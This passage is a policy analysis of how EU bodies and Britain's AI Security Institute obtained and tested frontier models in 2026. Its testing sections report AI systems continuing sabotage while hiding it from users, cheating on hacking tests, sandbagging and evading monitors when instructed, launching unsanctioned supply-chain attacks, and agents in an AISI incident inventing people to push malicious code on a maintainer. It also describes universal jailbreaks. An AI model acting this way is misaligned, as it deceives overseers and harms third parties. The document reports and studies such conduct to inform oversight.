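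Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party group as the Commission's president, complained more broadly that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's way of working did not suit such a fast-moving technology. The lack of staff explains some of the delay. A request for information mostly requires lawyers and some technical advice, but evaluating a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work. The unit would have to do this while reading documents from dozens of companies. Politics may also be a reason, as the New York Times found that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more firmly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

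In the Commission's defence, four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, and a fine that the Court of Justice later annulled would harm its authority more than a slow start. Demands for information may also change what companies do before any penalty. A developer that must explain in writing how it contains its models has to check how well it does so. Officials can then hold the developer to its answer, and if the explanation is poor, the developer may find it easier to fix the problem than to defend it.

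There is some evidence of such an effect. On 16 September, five days after Regnier's warning, OpenAI disclosed further cases of its models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission told Euractiv it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

But OpenAI might well have written its new framework without the AI Act, because it was under pressure from several directions that week. The researchers had just published their account of RubyGems, and current and former employees of AI companies were publicly voicing concerns. The heads of several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed the previous weekend to do more on safety after Anthropic's chief executive called for it. The US government was also taking an interest, and by mid-October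 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, had demanded documents from both companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

It is much easier to credit the Act with informing European officials than with making testing safer. The Act gave OpenAI and Anthropic a legal reason to brief the Commission in July, and it allowed the AI Office to demand more information when their voluntary documents fell short. The companies' answers about what they have changed would help show whether this also led to safer testing, but the Commission was still assessing them in early December.

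## How the UK institute tests models and what testing changes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has none of the Commission's enforcement powers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Parliament would have to pass a law before AISI could compel a company to share a model. Yet AISI has repeatedly tested leading American models before release, while the Commission's AI Office had not announced any evaluations under the AI Act by early December 2026.

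Developers cooperate with AISI because they benefit from the testing. AISI's staff look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards and report them to the company, which can fix them before criminals find them. They also have national security expertise that few companies have. A developer can also cite the tests when customers or politicians ask whether its model is safe, which is a reason to read developers' praise of AISI with some caution.

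### Staff, agreements and the American counterpart

AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government claimed in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world. By then, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people to government, even though private companies pay more.

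AISI gets early access through voluntary agreements. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign these with both AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes tested its products in parallel. AISI worked on the safeguards against biological misuse, while CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a session about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

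The institutes also run some tests together. In July 2026 they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. Once a model's weights are public, testers can examine it without the developer's cooperation. Testing closed American models still requires that cooperation, and AISI may also need the US government's. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, which interrupted AISI's access to new models for 17 days.

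### One model's path through testing

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) the same day. The card contains one of the fuller public accounts of what AISI does with an unreleased model.

OpenAI used a second AI model to monitor Sol's conversations and block dangerous answers. AISI's testers could read this monitor's reasoning and the exact policy it enforced, and could see immediately how the system had classified each of their attempts. An ordinary attacker would see only whether a request succeeded. AISI could also read Sol's full chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes down as it works), which it had not been able to do for OpenAI's two previous models.

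The time AISI has to test a model varies a lot. It worked on the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025, and the two teams met roughly weekly. It had four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026, for its main hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November.

**Safeguards.** AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many forbidden requests. In every round of testing, they found some that worked for hacking requests, often within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed as capable as before. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, and then AISI tried again.

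AISI gave Sol the role of an AI safety researcher and tested whether it would sabotage the work by deliberately doing it badly. It found no confirmed case. In a harder version of the test, the sabotage had already begun when Sol took over, and Sol actively continued it about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, Sol mentioned the sabotage in its reasoning but not in what it told the user.

Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in the hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. AISI found that monitors that read Sol's reasoning caught unwanted behaviour much more reliably than those that saw only its actions.

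The public learned of these results from OpenAI's summary. AISI also publishes its own reports, though often after the launch. Its next two reports on OpenAI's flagship models came out 25 and 14 days after the models did.

OpenAI decided that Sol's safeguards were good enough after its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. AISI had no part in the decision to release the model. It had told OpenAI to expect more jailbreaks of the same kind, and OpenAI reported that warning in the system card but still released Sol.

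Another weakness of the sabotage results is that a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. Sol showed signs of recognising the test in 3.2% of the first set of sabotage trials and 9% of the second. AISI therefore advised caution about applying the results to ordinary use. These percentages are probably minimums, because testers can't count trials in which a model recognises the test without showing it.

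The problem is likely to get worse. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra, its next flagship, was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being caught. OpenAI had not seen it do this unprompted to any worrying extent, but a testing institute relies heavily on noticing when a model isn't trying.

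### The hacking tests of 2026

AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. It also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level tasks. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

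Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The first success on the second range is better evidence of improvement. A test covers only one version of a model, and the developer may have a stronger one within weeks.

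AISI has published less about Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that Mythos 5 came second to GPT-5.6 Sol on The Last Ones. The same comparison found that the best open-weight models were four to five months behind closed ones on 70 hacking tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. This short gap limits what AISI can achieve by improving a closed model's safeguards, because an attacker who waits a few months may be able to download a similar model with no effective safeguards.

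By the autumn AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It represents a company that does sensitive research and follows many standard security practices. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

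| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in the company's safety policy. Sol's failure also fits the rating OpenAI gave it in July, which was one level lower because Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets.

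AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network, so the test does not show that a member of the public could do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI had only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, and a typical run took most of a day, so it would have had little time to correct the mistake and start again. It plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because completing the range doesn't reveal the upper limit of a model's abilities.

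AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra for a different danger before its launch in September. It wanted to know whether the model would attack outside targets without permission during a hacking exercise. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reported that the model did so in 29.2% of simulations. The rate was higher than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

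OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning it keeps more closely to what its developer and users want. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings can be true, because ordinary coding is very different from a hacking exercise with the safeguards off. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary at launch would have thought the new model was simply better at staying within its limits. This is a good argument for an outside tester who can publish findings, even 25 days late.

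### What developers changed

The clearest effects of testing are repairs to safeguards. During work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of the classifiers that detect dangerous content. It also closed gaps that could let harmful material enter or leave the product unchecked.

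AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar change across the industry. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but the effort required rose 40-fold between two of the models.

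OpenAI might have found some of these flaws itself, because it was running other testing campaigns at the same time, which took more than 5,000 hours. But GPT-5.6 Sol's testing suggests that AISI adds something. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and AISI's testers still kept finding new ones. AISI's testers had inside information that criminals lack, so criminals might not have found the same jailbreaks. Still, this comes close to meeting the counterfactual test of influence, because OpenAI blocked particular attacks after AISI reported them.

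AISI's work also benefits users outside Britain as much as British users, because OpenAI has little reason to limit repairs such as a stronger classifier to one country.

There is no documented case of AISI's findings leading a developer to change a model's risk rating. OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level and announced this on 3 September, three months before AISI published its supporting evidence. Outside confirmation is useful to other governments, which would otherwise have only the company's word. But a company raising a rating because AISI had found it too low would be a stronger sign of influence.

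There is also no public evidence that AISI has caused a developer to withhold or delay a model. The closest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested before deployment and Anthropic judged too powerful for general release. Anthropic may have taken AISI's results into account, but no public source attributes the decision to them, and the company had its own evidence of what the model could do. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards between the version AISI tested and the one it launched, but did not say that AISI's test was the reason.

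Private conversations could have had effects that neither side has disclosed. A developer that delayed a launch by a week to fix a safeguard would not have to announce it, and AISI has reason to be discreet about companies whose goodwill it needs. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence against such effects than it would be for a regulator that has to publish its decisions.

OpenAI's largest known changes in 2026 were to its internal security. It isolated its models more strictly, encrypted stored versions of them, monitored everything they did with tools, and paused work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI attributes these measures to its models' break-in at Hugging Face and its own conclusion that GPT-6 Astra might be "Critical". The accident and the internal rating appear to have led to more change than any outside test did.

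AISI's findings can also help people who have no influence over developers. After the December report, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. An early warning of what a model can do may be the most useful result of testing for a government that can't stop the model's release.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

In July 2026 AISI had an accident similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models. The models had access to the open internet so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

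AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm.

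Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, misbehaving in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates are not a fair comparison of the two models. AISI had set up some of the runs wrongly, which led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its instructions to solve the task, and some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones. AISI also could not tell whether the agents always understood that they were acting in the real world.

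The misbehaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the test as it ran. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider.

It had also had a hint from an earlier episode. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published more than two weeks earlier, mentions that Sol had run code on an outside service during an impossible task and triggered a security alert at AISI. That episode was minor, but it also involved a task the model couldn't solve and a connection to the internet.

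AISI's account is much more detailed than what most companies publish about their accidents. AISI informed the owners of the software platform involved and began checking its past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, though the two had not yet agreed what the review would cover. AISI promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and better checks that tasks are solvable. It has visibly done some of this, running the September test of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation and keeping the internet off throughout the Zero Energy test. But the setup error in that test shows that AISI still makes mistakes in preparing its tests.

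The accident matters for AISI's influence because its access depends on developers' trust. AISI needs developers to remove a model's safeguards so that it can measure the worst the model can do, and a developer that doubts AISI can contain such a model has a good excuse to give it less access. Officials are also in a weaker position to criticise OpenAI's containment if the British government's own experts failed in much the same way. But the accident gave AISI first-hand evidence of a danger that it could then test for in the next model.

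### Tools that other testers use

AISI also influences how others test models. Its Inspect framework is open-source software for building and running evaluations. Testers use it to define tasks, how a model should attempt them and how to score the answers, and can then run the same test on many models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States.

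A shared framework makes it easier for institutes to repeat each other's tests and check the results, and small institutes don't have to build their own software. AISI has continued to publish such tools, including one that detects when a test has run long enough to give a stable result. This matters because a single run of a frontier model can cost hundreds of dollars.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri hope that Inspect will become the standard for governments, testing companies and developers. Even then, it would affect developers only indirectly, because it determines how people run a test, while the developer still decides which results would be bad enough to stop a launch. Inspect's main advantage for Britain is that nobody in Washington can easily take it away. If AISI lost its early access to American models, other testers could keep using its software.

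### Competition from private evaluators

Outside bodies other than AISI now have deep access too. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, beginning on 3 June. Like AISI, they could read the monitor's reasoning and see how it classified their attempts.

Testing by private evaluators has also led to fixes. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before the launch. It found that an early version rarely refused certain dangerous requests when OpenAI's classifiers were off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. AISI's testing has had the same kind of effect, but no government was involved in this case.

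Other evaluators test much of what AISI tests. Like AISI, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a sharp rise in hacking ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Apollo Research tested Sol for deception. METR tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete alone, but Sol cheated so often that METR did not consider the result reliable. METR instead relied partly on incident reports that OpenAI had shared with it.

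Developers have begun to embed evaluators such as METR in their organisations. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and internal use, whereas AISI usually sees a model when it is nearly finished. The July accidents happened during internal use, so embedded staff are better placed to notice the next one. An American evaluator would also be less affected than AISI if the US government decided to keep foreign governments away from new models.

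AISI keeps some advantages over private evaluators. It doesn't need developers as customers, it can work with Britain's intelligence and cybersecurity experts, and it can brief ministers on findings too sensitive to publish. A private evaluator may be just as competent and honest, but it has no duty to tell the British government, or any other, what it has learned. If developers come to rely mainly on private evaluators, governments outside the United States may know less about their models, even if the models are tested as well as before.

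## When governments were refused or delayed access to models

A government that tests models by agreement can test only what developers choose to share. In 2026, two European public bodies, AISI and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, each had to wait for an Anthropic model or go without it.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ENISA | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | No access in May | Before release |
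| Claude Mythos 5 | June, to selected partners | September | By July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to US organisations | Not by 10 September | Not before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | About a week after release | Before release |

### ENISA's five-month wait

Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group of vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was very good at finding security flaws. AISI had already tested the model by then, but ENISA was not in the group.

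In early May the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the risks. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that her office had talked with Anthropic but had not obtained the model. Thirty MEPs from six political groups wrote to the Commission that month to demand access for ENISA.

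OpenAI took advantage of its rival's difficulty. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering access to the company's latest model, and OpenAI also began contacting member states.

Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic made its own offer in late May after lobbying by the EU. The two sides then argued for months about what ENISA could see and do. The US export-control order of June, which made Anthropic switch off its newest models, added to the delay. Techzine writes that when the order ended, Mythos 5 came back only for approved US organisations. AISI must have been an exception, because it was running Mythos 5 in late July.

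On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA may use the model only for defence. It did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing. A version with strong safeguards could give quite different results from one without them.

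Sources differ on when ENISA's access began. Techzine writes that Anthropic granted access three months before testing started, and counts ENISA among the roughly 200 organisations in an expanded Project Glasswing. But when the offer became public in early June, an ENISA source told Agence Europe that access had "not yet been confirmed" (Pisonero Hernández, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Commission spokesman Regnier referred at the time to "potential future access". The Next Web calls the June arrangement an agreement in principle, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) dates the access to September. ENISA therefore almost certainly had an offer in June, and perhaps a place on Anthropic's list, but no working access until September.

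Opinions also differ on how much harm the delay did. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's committee that companies were already finding and patching their own flaws with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, wanted governments to work on basic security whether or not they had Mythos. Both had an interest in sounding calm, but Mythos was one of several strong models by then, and ENISA could defend European networks without it, though less well. Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5 by the time ENISA could test it, and the delay left ENISA less time to prepare for attacks that similar models would soon make possible.

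### Why OpenAI was faster

ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, but waited five months for access to Mythos, counting from its first announcement, or three months counting from the release of Mythos 5. This comparison makes OpenAI look a little more cooperative than it was. OpenAI was releasing Astra commercially, so giving it to a public agency added little risk, while Anthropic had never made Mythos generally available. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to appear helpful while European politicians were criticising its competitor Anthropic.

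Even OpenAI gave ENISA access to Astra only after releasing it. ENISA could warn European organisations about what the model could do, but unlike AISI's testers, it could not find flaws in time for OpenAI to fix them before launch.

Europe was probably responsible for some of the delay over Mythos. According to Pisonero Hernández's source, the remaining problem in June was agreeing on a framework for "secure access" on the European side. A model that can break into networks needs somewhere safe to run, and AISI had been building such facilities since 2023. The Commission and ENISA are now writing a blueprint for access to advanced models. With the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, they are also building a secure testing platform, which they expect to finish by the end of 2026. If the platform works, developers will no longer be able to cite the lack of a secure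 place to run their models as a reason for delay.

### Did the August powers make the difference?

Regnier said in May that the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once its new enforcement powers took effect in August. ENISA received access 39 days after they did. The Next Web described this as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act working as intended.

That probably overstates the Act's influence. Anthropic made its offer about two months before the Commission could compel anything. Article 92 gives the AI Office, not ENISA, the power to examine a model, and Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 on the EU market, since only selected partners could use it. If legal pressure had secured the access, officials would presumably have insisted on the newest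 version.

The Commission's powers may have had a smaller effect. Anthropic knew from May that the Commission might soon make a formal demand, which gave it a reason to settle on terms it could negotiate. The Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement, so outsiders cannot rule this out. But the US government's position may have mattered just as much. If Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations after June, it probably needed at least tacit US consent to include an EU agency.

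### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

AISI had been the best-placed foreign tester until September, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises the newspaper's report, which said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. The British government did not criticise Anthropic. A spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

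On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

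On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to a Reuters summary in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal allows developers to share models with AISI early but does not require them to. In November OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

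Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The restriction may have lasted longer, because the White House must have made its request before Politico learned of it. More than three weeks before Politico's report, AISI had already missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 ahead of its launch.

### What is known about the motives

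AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 before launch is well documented. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it, and Anthropic described the model in its announcement as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". The White House request is also fairly well established, because officials in both countries discussed it with reporters.

The link between the White House's request and AISI's exclusion is an inference. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far, but no public account gives its date. If the request came after 1 September, it cannot explain why Anthropic had already left AISI out. The best evidence of an earlier link is Anthropic's launch announcement, in which the company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The government was therefore involved from the start, but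 the announcement does not show whether officials or Anthropic decided to exclude AISI.

OpenAI, by contrast, gave AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. US agencies may already have finished reviewing Astra, which would fit the official's claim that reviewing models first was a standing policy. Alternatively, the request may have come later, or OpenAI may not yet have agreed to it. These explanations differ in how much choice they imply Anthropic had.

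Commentators offered their own explanations, several of which The Next Web collected. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist alongside the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. AISI's accident in July, when Mythos 5 took most of the harmful actions, might also have made Anthropic cautious, but nobody has reported that it did.

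McBride's prediction looks too pessimistic so far, because the White House changed course within weeks. But the reversal doesn't refute the argument about how Washington sees foreign testers. AISI regained access because American officials changed their minds, and they could change them again.

### The British debate on compulsory testing

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, under a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, Parliament had still not passed such a law. In an April answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan 2026), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended regulating most AI systems at the point of use. Under this approach, a financial regulator would regulate a bank's use of AI, for example, and nobody would license the underlying model.

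Events that summer made that position harder to defend. In July the Commons science committee, citing US restrictions on the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in a letter dated 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She wrote before Britain learned that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1.

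Narayan told an interviewer at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material mostly risks a civil lawsuit. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would not apply to models that American companies train in the United States and sell in Britain.

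A few days later he sounded more open to a law. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but warned that no country could deal with these risks alone.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, made the fullest case for a law. The committee, whose members come from three parties, praised AISI but stressed that it is not a regulator. The committee argued that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or that companies will disclose incidents, and does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

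The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The EU has tried to fill several of the same gaps with the AI Act and its voluntary code of practice.

| Gap in Britain | Nearest EU provision |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Companies set their own risk tiers under the code |
| Legal powers to obtain access to models | Article 92 of the Act |
| Independent checks of safety claims | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
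| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Some duties, but lawyers dispute how far they reach |
| Safety evidence before release | A report under the code, sometimes three weeks after launch |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Article 55 of the Act |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Article 93 of the Act, for the EU market only |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | Recall, which cannot retrieve downloaded copies |
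| Liability and redress | The Act gives victims no right to compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A directive that probably doesn't cover staff in the United States |

The EU has clear legal powers to address three of the ten gaps: access, incident reporting and restricting a model. For most of the others, it relies on the code or leaves much of the gap unfilled. A British law that filled all ten would therefore go well beyond the AI Act, which matters when comparing how developers are likely to react.

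The committee did not think access powers would be enough on their own. It suggested combining specific laws with new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, an international convention and a general duty on developers to prevent harm. It also acknowledged that most of the developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

### AISI's warning and the government's answer

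On 29 November, AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

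The letter strengthens the case for giving governments early access to models. If safety methods may fail as models improve, a developer's assurance about its last model is weak evidence that its next one is safe.

Burnham responded with four principles: people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must check how developers manage those risks, and everyone should aim to get the most benefit from the technology. He suggested the experts might work inside the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote the November report, asked whether developers would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted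 governments to intervene.

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, also called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. She put AISI's annual funding at £80 million and annual global spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

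Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a domestic law the next day. He told the BBC that it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His main worry was that Britain might regulate and lose access to frontier models as a result, which he called "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Britain would then lack the tools it needs to defend itself against other people's AI.

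### Would a law cost Britain access?

Reynolds was answering calls to slow AI down, and the objection is strongest against a law with that aim. If Britain limited how capable models could be, developers would have good reason to leave the market. Requiring developers to let AISI test their models would burden them much less, and they evidently find that burden acceptable, since they already allow the tests voluntarily.

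The EU's experience also counts against the objection. The large American developers, including Meta, still sell their main models in Europe despite the AI Act's duties and fines. OpenAI gave ENISA its new flagship a month after fines became possible. ENISA waited far longer than AISI for Mythos, but nobody has shown that the AI Act caused the delay. The lack of a secure European testing platform is a simpler explanation.

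Britain had no such law and still lost access. The June order cut British users off from Anthropic's newest models, and AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

But Reynolds could fairly reply that Britain's economy is roughly a fifth the size of the EU's, so a developer has less to lose by leaving. In the earlier invented example, the EU market was worth 1,000 a year to a developer. If the British market is worth 200, the developer would accept a rule that costs it 150 but leave over one that costs 300. It would accept either rule to stay in the EU.

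The British campaigners want launches to wait for an official test. The EU has also never tried this, because the AI Act doesn't require it. Developers have tolerated paperwork, questions and the threat of fines in the EU, but that doesn't show how they would react if British officials could delay a launch.

The largest drawback of mandatory British testing might be a conflict with Washington. If Britain had required AISI to test every model before its British launch, and the White House had then made its September request, OpenAI and Anthropic could have obeyed both governments only by launching later in Britain. If US agencies took three weeks and AISI another week, British customers would have waited a month longer than American ones. That delay would have done real harm, though much less than losing the models altogether. The harm would become serious if Washington refused to let AISI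 see a model at all.

A legal duty might also make the testing worse. Developers now show AISI things that few statutes would list, such as the reasoning of the system that monitors a model's conversations. A company forced to share might let its lawyers decide what to hand over and provide only what the law specifies. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, takes the opposite view and says an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth". Both concerns are reasonable, and Parliament could partly address them by keeping the voluntary agreements and using legal powers only when a developer refuses.

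Even a law covering models on sale in Britain would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. The EU has the same problem with models that developers keep off the EU market. A broader law could require any company with customers or staff in Britain to provide access to its models, whether or not it sold them there, but it would be much more likely to provoke the reaction that Reynolds fears.

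The British government prefers an international agreement. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before those talks finish. An agreement that included the United States would remove the conflict between British and American demands, but the administration that asked developers in September to keep their models from AISI would have to agree to it.

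## How Washington limits what other governments can do

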